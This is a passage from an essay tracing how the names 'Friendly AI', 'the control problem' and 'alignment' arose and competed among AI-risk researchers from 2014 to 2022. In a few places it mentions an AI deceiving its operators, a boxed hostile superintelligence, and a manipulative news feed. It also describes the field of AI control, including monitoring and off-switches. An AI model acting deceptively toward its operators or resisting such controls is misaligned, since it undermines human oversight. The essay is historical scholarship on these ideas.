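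He tried to settle the matter on 19 November 2016. Christiano (2016), in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, arranged the three words from broad to narrow:

- AI safety is about reducing any risk that AI poses.
- AI control is about making sure that AI systems try to do the right thing, and in particular that they "don't competently pursue the wrong thing".
- Value alignment is about building systems that share people's preferences.

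A driverless car that crashes because of a faulty sensor is unsafe, but the crash is not a failure of control, because the car had the right goal. A news feed that skilfully keeps its readers angry to get clicks is a failure of control. Its designers might fix it by teaching it what people value, which would be value alignment. Or they might build it to take only the actions its users would approve of, an idea Christiano had explored on the blog. That would solve the control problem without giving the machine human values.

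Christiano's "control" was narrower than Bostrom's because it depended on what the AI was trying to do. A hostile superintelligence in a perfectly secure box would satisfy Bostrom's definition, because its keepers would control what it did, but not Christiano's, because it would still be trying to do the wrong thing. Christiano's term was also broader in scope, since it applied to any AI system and not only to superintelligent ones.

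### Safety, benefit and alignment

The year's best-known technical paper on the subject, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the name "safety" instead. Published in June 2016 by six researchers including Dario Amodei and Christiano, it is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed systems. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. Bostrom worried about failures of this kind, but these were on a scale that a machine-learning engineer could test. When the paper came out, Christiano's own blog was called *AI Control*. In 2021 an editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment* called the paper the most cited and best-known in AI safety.

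Bostrom's institute, FHI, also used other names. In the spring of 2016, it ran a series of talks with MIRI, which MIRI (2016) announced in its newsletter as the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, a name taken from FLI's open letter. Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich gave two of the opening talks, and an invitation to a series on the control problem might have appealed less to Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. In the same newsletter, MIRI called papers by Marcus Hutter's group in Australia "AI alignment papers", although their titles mention suicide and value learning rather than alignment.

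MIRI's researchers were using "alignment" too. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote of the need to "align ML systems with their designers' intentions" using techniques that would keep working as the systems became more intelligent. That aim is almost the same as Bostrom's in chapter 9, except that Bostrom wrote of the sponsor rather than the designers.

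Russell wrote about a "value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay, according to a commenter in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong. The commenter also found the phrase "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, but hardly anyone had cited it, and Russell may not have known of it. When he founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, he called it the Center for Human-Compatible AI. OpenAI, which opened in December 2015, described its goal as benefiting humanity as a whole.

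The funder GiveWell chose the plainest name. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which probably dates from 2015, recommends Bostrom's book to readers who want to learn about the subject. But the title uses ordinary words that a donor could understand without having read Bostrom.

The United States government also used the word "control". In the summer of 2016, MIRI reported that its staff had attended the White House's "Workshop on Safety and Control in AI". That title puts "control" beside "safety", which looks more like FLI's use of "Control" as one heading among several than like Bostrom's use of it to name the whole problem.

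| Audience | Example | Name for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Readers interested in philosophy and technology ethics | Danaher's posts; Agar | "The control problem" |
| Readers of futures studies | Brundage | "AI safety"; once, "superintelligence control" |
| People who followed FLI and MIRI | Dewey's essay, in Conn | "The superintelligence control problem" |
| Wikipedia's readers | The copy in Encyclopedia | "AI-control problem" |
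| Readers of a technical blog | Christiano | "AI control" |
| Machine-learning researchers | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "AI safety"; "accidents" |
| Researchers at the FHI and MIRI talks | MIRI | "Robust and beneficial AI" |
| Technical researchers close to MIRI | Taylor and colleagues | "Alignment" |
| Donors | GiveWell | "Potential risks" |
| Guests of the White House | MIRI | "Safety and control" |

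The phrase "the control problem" was most common among people discussing Bostrom's book or summarising its ideas. Those who wanted machine-learning researchers to get involved usually used other terms.

### Why a raw count would mislead

Anyone who searched a library of scientific papers for "control problem" would find a huge number of results, and most of them would have nothing to do with Bostrom. Engineers have used the term for decades. In control engineering, a system has a state *x* (the temperature of a room, say) and an input *u* (the setting of the heater), and the state changes according to a known rule:

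dx/dt = f(x, u)

An optimal control problem is to choose the control input *u* over time to minimize a total, such as discomfort plus the fuel bill. The heater is not more intelligent than the engineer, and nobody worries that it will resist being controlled.

Limiting the search to AI papers would not remove these results. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards, the "control problem" is finding the best way to behave, as distinct from the "prediction problem" of estimating how well a given way of behaving will turn out. A 1983 reinforcement learning paper about balancing a pole on a moving cart has "difficult learning control problems" in its title. Reinforcement learning grew rapidly in the mid-2010s, so the number of AI papers containing "control problem" could have risen after 2014 even without *Superintelligence*.

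A fairer count would include only papers that also mentioned superintelligence or cited Bostrom, and someone would need to read a sample to check what "the control problem" meant in them. Counting citations alone would not work, because Brundage discussed Bostrom's book at length without using the phrase.

### What the words mean now

Russell returned to "control" after trying several other names. The commenter on LessWrong traced Russell's wording from "value alignment" through "robustly beneficial" and "provably beneficial" AI to "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The phrase was still in scholarly use in 2022, when Yampolskiy listed "control problem" among the keywords of a cybersecurity journal article arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

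Most technical researchers adopted "alignment" instead. Christiano renamed his blog *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018. In August 2020 a Wikipedia editor who had worked in several AI safety laboratories proposed a new article on alignment. He wrote on Wikipedia's discussion page that researchers no longer took "AI control" to include alignment, and that "control problem" was still used in some popular writing. By June 2022 editors had renamed the article "AI control problem" to "AI alignment".

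"AI control" has since become the name of a more specialised field. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines it in teaching material as the means of restraining an AI system that acts against human interests, including monitoring, physical or virtual constraints and an off-switch. Alignment, by contrast, aims to prevent conflict between the system's preferences and people's. In 2016 Christiano had used "AI control" for the work of making sure that an AI system was not trying to do the wrong thing, whereas researchers in the newer field plan for the possibility that it is.

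## Why "Friendly AI" lost ground

In the autumn of 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, researchers at MIRI replaced "Friendly AI", their founder's term, with "aligned" AI in their main research document. They did not adopt Bostrom's term, "the control problem". A good explanation has to cover both why they dropped "Friendly AI" and why they didn't use Bostrom's term, and most of the evidence is a few dated drafts and what people remembered years later.

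### Drafts and memories

Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the LessWrong discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The word "aligned" was already used in descriptions such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before it became part of MIRI's name for the kind of AI it wanted to build.

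Bensinger also recalled that Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. Another participant reported asking Russell about this at an event and hearing him say he had not coined the name. Both reports could be true, since Russell could have suggested a word he did not coin. "Value alignment" had already appeared in the little-read 2002 conference paper.

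The commenter davidad, who traced the word's history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, gave a slightly different account, in which Bensinger picked up the phrase from Russell's November 2014 essay and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. The dates only just allow this, since MIRI had changed its drafts by 20 November. A private suggestion followed by a public essay would better fit the timing of the drafts.

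According to a longer account from MIRI's side, written after a conversation with Yudkowsky, the field was becoming established by 2014, and both Russell and MIRI wanted a new name for "the Friendly AI problem". In this account, both disliked Bostrom's phrase, "the control problem", so Russell proposed "the alignment problem". The writer advised caution, because Nate Soares, who had co-written the agenda, thought the account did not quite match his own memory.

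The story is also less certain because Russell put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, an odd choice if he had disliked the phrase. He may have changed his mind, or people at MIRI may have remembered their own dislike as his.

The draft dates are the strongest part of this testimony, although they rest on Bensinger's report of documents that few others have seen. Memory is reasonable evidence that Russell and MIRI discussed names, but weaker evidence of why they chose one, because "alignment" was already the established term and its advantages were familiar by the time anyone wrote the story down.

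### Two versions of one agenda

MIRI released the agenda in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out three challenges for anyone building a machine smarter than people:

- The machine must reliably pursue the goals its builders give it.
- The builders must find a way to specify beneficial goals formally.
- The machine must help its programmers improve its design, since the first version will contain mistakes.

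MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This is very close to the old meaning of "Friendly AI", so MIRI's aim had changed much less than its name for it.

The oldest surviving copy cites works dated 2015, so it may not be exactly what MIRI first released. But Paul Christiano later noted that a web archive had saved a copy with this definition on 3 January 2015, so the definition appeared at most a few weeks after the release.

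The agenda clearly shows Bostrom's influence. Soares and Fallenstein put "superintelligence", the title of Bostrom's book, in their own title, took their definition of the word from the book, and cited the book for their claim that most goals would give a machine reasons to deceive its operators. But their introduction used neither "Friendly AI" nor "the control problem", which was the title of the book's ninth chapter.

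MIRI later replaced this version with a rewrite, which a participant in the LessWrong discussion dated to 2017. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, kept the original report number, 2014–8, so the rewrite is easy to mistake for a text of 2014. It differs in several ways that matter here:

| Earlier version | Rewrite |
|---|---|
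| "Superintelligence" in the title | "Machine Intelligence" in the title |
| A section called "The Value Learning Problem" | The section is called "Value Specification" |
| An architecture that is "alignable in the first place" | An architecture that people can align "with some end goal" |
| "Aligned with human interests", with no qualification | A footnote prefers "the interests of sentient beings", to include animals and any sentient machines |
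| In the introduction, "aligned" describes a machine | In the introduction, "superintelligence alignment" is also a kind of research that gets too little effort |

The last change matters most for dating the terms. In 2014, "aligned" described a machine, as "Friendly" had. A historian who relied on the rewrite would conclude that MIRI already called a line of research "superintelligence alignment" that year, but the name may have come later.

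Bensinger recalled that MIRI left "value" out of the name because he and his colleagues did not want people to think that value learning was the whole problem. He also found "value alignment" confusing because people do not usually speak of a machine's "values", and because Yudkowsky had used "value" specifically to mean what humanity truly prefers.

### What people disliked about each name

None of Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom or Russell seems to have published an argument in 2014 for dropping "Friendly AI". Russell's essay that autumn was about what AI research should aim for. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported on 8 December that he had urged researchers to rethink their goals. That advice fits well with a word like "aligned", which describes how researchers should design a machine from the start, but it is not a stated reason for choosing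 the word.

The best evidence from the time is an exchange on LessWrong before *Superintelligence* came out. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, had noticed Christiano and another participant writing of "AI control problems". He wanted to discuss the phrase before many people adopted it, and he had three objections:

- Control is not the same as safety or Friendliness. A person could have perfect control of an AI and still be very dangerous, because most people are neither very altruistic nor very rational.
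- The phrase suggests that people can solve the problem by gradually improving whatever controls they start with. Dai thought they would first have to solve deep questions in philosophy.
- It sounds like engineering. "Control problems" already meant things like keeping an aircraft steady, so people might underestimate the difficulty or assume that more money and staff would solve it.

The other participant, who was in touch with Bostrom about the book, replied that Bostrom used the term and that it conveniently separated the problems AI creates from the problems society already has. He agreed that it was ambiguous and promised to mention this to Bostrom, but the alternatives seemed worse to him. "Friendliness just sounds silly," he wrote. He argued that "safe" left out the aim of getting some benefit from an AI, since people could make one safe just by limiting what it could do.

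Dai then suggested replacements for "Friendly AI", including "human-optimal AI" and "normative AI". He had already suggested "optimal AI" to Muehlhauser, who did not like it. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field before people called it alignment. So people close to MIRI were looking for a new name before they got one from Bostrom's book, and people who knew Bostrom were already using the phrase "control problem".

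In a later explanation of its terminology, probably by Yudkowsky, MIRI also objected that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it. It objected to "AI safety" because the term suggests something that engineers add to a finished design. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", since staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge.

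These objections suggest what kind of name MIRI wanted, but they don't show which faults in "Friendly AI" caused it to lose ground. Five explanations are worth testing.

### Did "friendly" mislead people?

The simplest explanation is that "friendly" made outsiders think of a cheerful robot. If so, writers who used the term would have had to keep explaining that they meant something else, and a replacement term would have removed that need.

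Yudkowsky explained in a 2008 chapter that he capitalised "Friendly" to rule out the word's everyday meaning, and Wikipedia's editors still had to warn readers about it in 2014. The remark about silliness shows that tone was a problem too, since a researcher who understood "Friendly AI" might still not want to say it to a colleague.

Insiders were confused too. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong post from when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, found four definitions in writings by people at MIRI and FHI. ("Tabooing" a word, on LessWrong, means explaining what you mean without using it.) These writings defined Friendly AI as an AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole, an AI with specified motivations, an AI "designed to be of low risk", or an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function".

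The post showed how this could undermine an argument. In their long paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had used the "low risk" definition, and had argued that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI that didn't need an oracle's restrictions. That argument works only if "friendly" means that the machine has the right goals. An oracle might be low-risk only because it sits in a locked room answering questions, and its builders might have no idea how to make one that would be safe outside.

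One of the three replied that they had meant an AI with a utility function and apologised if this was unclear. Muehlhauser replied that his forthcoming article with Bostrom would be too short to clear up the confusion. The larger worry in the post was that people might switch from the broad meaning, which nobody could object to, to a narrow one. They would then seem to have argued for a particular design when they had only changed definitions.

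The name "Friendly AI" had most of its faults from 2001, yet people at MIRI kept using it for thirteen years. The faults alone can't explain why it lost ground when it did, and the most likely explanation is that MIRI's audience changed. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion that October, Yudkowsky still spoke of "a Friendly AI". He said MIRI was trying to gather "a community of people who do research work" more than a set of people who would influence others. It's much easier to teach a small group of recruits what the capital letter in "Friendly" means than to teach a whole profession.

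By August 2014, a month after Bostrom's book appeared in Britain, MIRI was already trying other terms. It published an introduction to its work that was mainly about "AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. The introduction compared the problem to checking the software of a Mars rover that nobody can steer from Earth. It described Yudkowsky as an advocate of "high-assurance AGI, or 'friendly AI'", with the old name second and in quotation marks. "High assurance" is a safety engineering term for systems that need very strong evidence that they will work as intended.

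Two facts weaken this explanation. First, Russell and Norvig had written in their textbook of goals that would "remain friendly", apparently without embarrassment, and the August introduction quoted them. Second, the terms that replaced "Friendly AI" have also needed explaining. "The control problem" suggests containment to people who have not read chapter 9. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bensinger defended "AI alignment" but admitted that Russell and Christiano used the term in different ways.

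### Yudkowsky's term

A rival explanation is that "Friendly AI" was too closely associated with one man and his institute. Outsiders would then have treated it as the name of his proposal and chosen another term for the general problem.

Some writers treated "Friendly AI" as the name of one approach among several. A commenter on the tabooing post collected examples. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described it as "one particular approach" to giving machines morality and offered a different one. In 2011 Mark Waser presented his own scheme as "simpler, safer, and wiser" than Friendly AI. An earlier version of LessWrong's own wiki entry gave the term two meanings: any AI with a positive effect on humanity, and the particular designs that Yudkowsky thought could have that effect. Bostrom had used it in both ways in his book.

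"Friendly AI" lost ground because critics could not easily separate the name from Yudkowsky's ideas about how to build such an AI. Someone who thought his proposals hopeless might reasonably avoid a name that seemed to endorse them. The name's association with one author can't be the whole explanation, because "the control problem" was also one author's term. The Financial Times still credited it to Bostrom two years after his book, and philosophers used it anyway. Bostrom had not tied the term to a favourite design, so Agar could use it while arguing that Bostrom was wrong to worry.

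Although "Friendly AI" was MIRI's own name, MIRI gave it up within five months of Bostrom's book, which makes sense if it cared more about getting other people to work on the problem than about getting credit for naming it. "Alignment" also had an advantage over both older names. If Bensinger remembers correctly, it came from the co-author of the standard AI textbook and MIRI used it from the start, so newcomers could adopt it without siding with any one group. But davidad argued in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. If so, a name that came from MIRI could still succeed as long as it did not sound like MIRI's.

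### A result or an open question

"The control problem" might have spread more easily than "Friendly AI" because it names a difficulty rather than something people hope to build. People can agree that a problem exists while disagreeing about how to solve it.

The name "the control problem" suited the philosophers because they could use it without taking a position on whether a Friendly AI was possible. Danaher, for example, could find fault with all eight methods he discussed without addressing that question. It was harder to be neutral about Friendly AI itself. Muehlhauser had written that it might be "incoherent and impossible", and the tabooing post began with the question of what he meant. He answered that a machine might be able to benefit humanity only by combining and extrapolating everyone's values, and that nobody might ever make sense of that idea. A field named after that goal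 would be in an awkward position if the goal turned out to be incoherent, whereas "the control problem" would still be an accurate name even if nobody could solve the problem.

But if this explanation is right, technical researchers should also have preferred a name for a problem to a name for a result. MIRI's first choice was "aligned AI", which names a result just as "Friendly AI" does. Grammar was not much of an obstacle, because people could add "problem" to any of these names. They wrote of "the Friendly AI problem" before 2014 and "the alignment problem" after it.

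"The control problem" did not favour any of Bostrom's eight methods, but readers who disagreed about what sort of problem it was did not see the phrase as neutral either. Dai complained that it implicitly favoured gradual improvement by engineers. MIRI later complained that it assumed a machine that was already hostile or pursuing the wrong goals.

### The book and its admirers

Bostrom's phrase also had the advantage of appearing in a bestseller from Oxford University Press. If the book's prestige was decisive, its other terms should have spread too, and most among people who admired the book.

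Bostrom's terms did not spread evenly. "The value-loading problem" had the same publisher and admirers as "the control problem", as well as its own chapter, and Bostrom used it in his TED talk, but it never became a name for the field. The comparison is imperfect because value loading is only part of the control problem, and one would not expect the whole to be named after a part. Still, this can happen, since Russell's "value alignment" was also about a machine's values, and its shortened form, "alignment", became the name that most technical researchers now use.

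"Superintelligence" is a better comparison because it was even more prominent in the same book, and MIRI did adopt it. The book's prestige had clearly reached MIRI, since the agenda cited the book repeatedly and included "superintelligence" in its own title. MIRI still didn't adopt "the control problem", so the book's prestige wasn't enough to get all of Bostrom's terms adopted.

The famous endorsers did even less to spread the phrase, because they recommended the book in their own words. People were already passing the phrase on through personal contact before publication, as the exchange between Dai and Bostrom's acquaintance shows. Oxford University Press then gave it a much larger audience and a page that scholars could cite, which is probably why it appeared so quickly in philosophy articles.

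The timing gives some support to the prestige explanation. The agenda drafts changed in the autumn after the book came out, and people at MIRI may have seen that a new audience was arriving. But the drafts still used "Friendly AI" more than three months after the book's British publication. That was plenty of time to copy its wording, so the wording alone probably wasn't enough to displace the old name.

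### Words from engineering and economics

Engineers already used the word "control", and economists already studied principal–agent problems. These familiar terms might have made AI risk, a subject few people knew, seem respectable. If so, engineers and computer scientists should have been the first to adopt "the control problem", because they knew the terms best.

Machine-learning researchers were among the slowest to adopt Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". Their field already used "control problem" in an engineering sense, and they mostly chose "safety" or "alignment" instead. Philosophers and journalists adopted Bostrom's phrase more readily, and few of them would have known the engineering term. The older meaning made the phrase confusing for specialists, which was one of Dai's reasons for objecting to it.

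MIRI, however, did not share his objection to sounding like engineers. Christiano later quoted Bensinger as wanting a name that kept attention on "system design and engineering", so that people could discuss technical questions without being drawn into arguments about bad actors or moral philosophy. Bensinger therefore thought "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" were too broad. MIRI still did not choose "control", the word engineers already used, so it must have disliked the word for another reason, most likely because it suggested a struggle with the machine.

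Researchers who gave up the word "control" still found the principal–agent problem, which Bostrom had taken from economics, useful. Around 2017 Bensinger wrote to about a dozen people who worked on the subject and proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He later explained that he meant what Bostrom had called the second principal–agent problem, the one between developers and their machine. Christiano had been using "control" for the same thing. He had no strong feelings about the name, so he went along with the others and renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*.

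Headline writers liked the word "control" partly because its everyday sense was also familiar, but that doesn't explain why a few journalists learned the fixed phrase "the control problem".

### Four names compared

Setting the four names side by side shows why no single explanation is enough.

| | Friendly AI | The control problem | The value-loading problem | Aligned AI, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
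| Everyday meaning that could mislead | Kindness or charm | Locks and off-switches | Little | Little |
| Whose term | Yudkowsky's | Bostrom's | Bostrom's | Used by Russell and MIRI from 2014 |
| What it names | A result | A problem | Part of a problem | A result, and later a field |
| Place in *Superintelligence* | A proposal in a box | Title of chapter 9 | A main subject of chapter 12 | Not one of its main labels |
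| Older technical use | None | Engineering and machine learning | None | A little-read paper of 2002 |
| Main users by 2016 | People around LessWrong | Philosophers, and journalists who had met Bostrom | Readers of the book | MIRI, Russell and researchers near them |

Association with a single author does not explain why "Friendly AI" lost ground to "the control problem", because both terms had that association. Nor does the prestige of *Superintelligence* explain which term technical researchers chose, since they adopted "alignment" even though the book used "the control problem". Even clarity and prestige together were not enough. "The value-loading problem" had no misleading everyday sense and also appeared in the book, but it was too narrow to become the name of the field.

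The best explanation is that "Friendly AI" had become a burden by 2014 because it sounded unserious to newcomers, who began to matter more as the field started to grow, and because it tied a general problem to Yudkowsky's proposals. This explains why its own users were ready to drop the term, but not what they replaced it with, since each audience had its own reasons for choosing a replacement. Philosophers had a convenient name, "the control problem", from a widely read book. Technical researchers wanted a word for a property they could design into a machine, and "control" suggested something people would do to the machine afterwards.

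This explanation is only a reconstruction. A handful of people discussed the names, and the recollections come mostly from one institute. A letter or draft in which Russell or Soares weighed "control" against "alignment" in 2014 could change the explanation considerably.

### Two replacements for one name

Among philosophers, "the control problem" more or less replaced "Friendly AI", as Danaher's posts show, though Agar kept some of the older wording. This replacement did not happen in most journalism, because most journalists had never used "Friendly AI".

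At MIRI, "aligned" replaced "Friendly" in the same document and with nearly the same definition, but its meaning then began to change. In 2014, an aligned machine had to have beneficial goals. By MIRI's later account, "aligned" in its July 2016 agenda was short for "aligned with the interests of the operators". A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator with harmful goals would meet the 2016 definition but not the 2014 one, and it would also count as a solution to Bostrom's control problem. Some technical researchers had given up "Friendly AI" and chosen not to use "the control problem", but within two years they were using "aligned" for something much closer to what Bostrom had meant.
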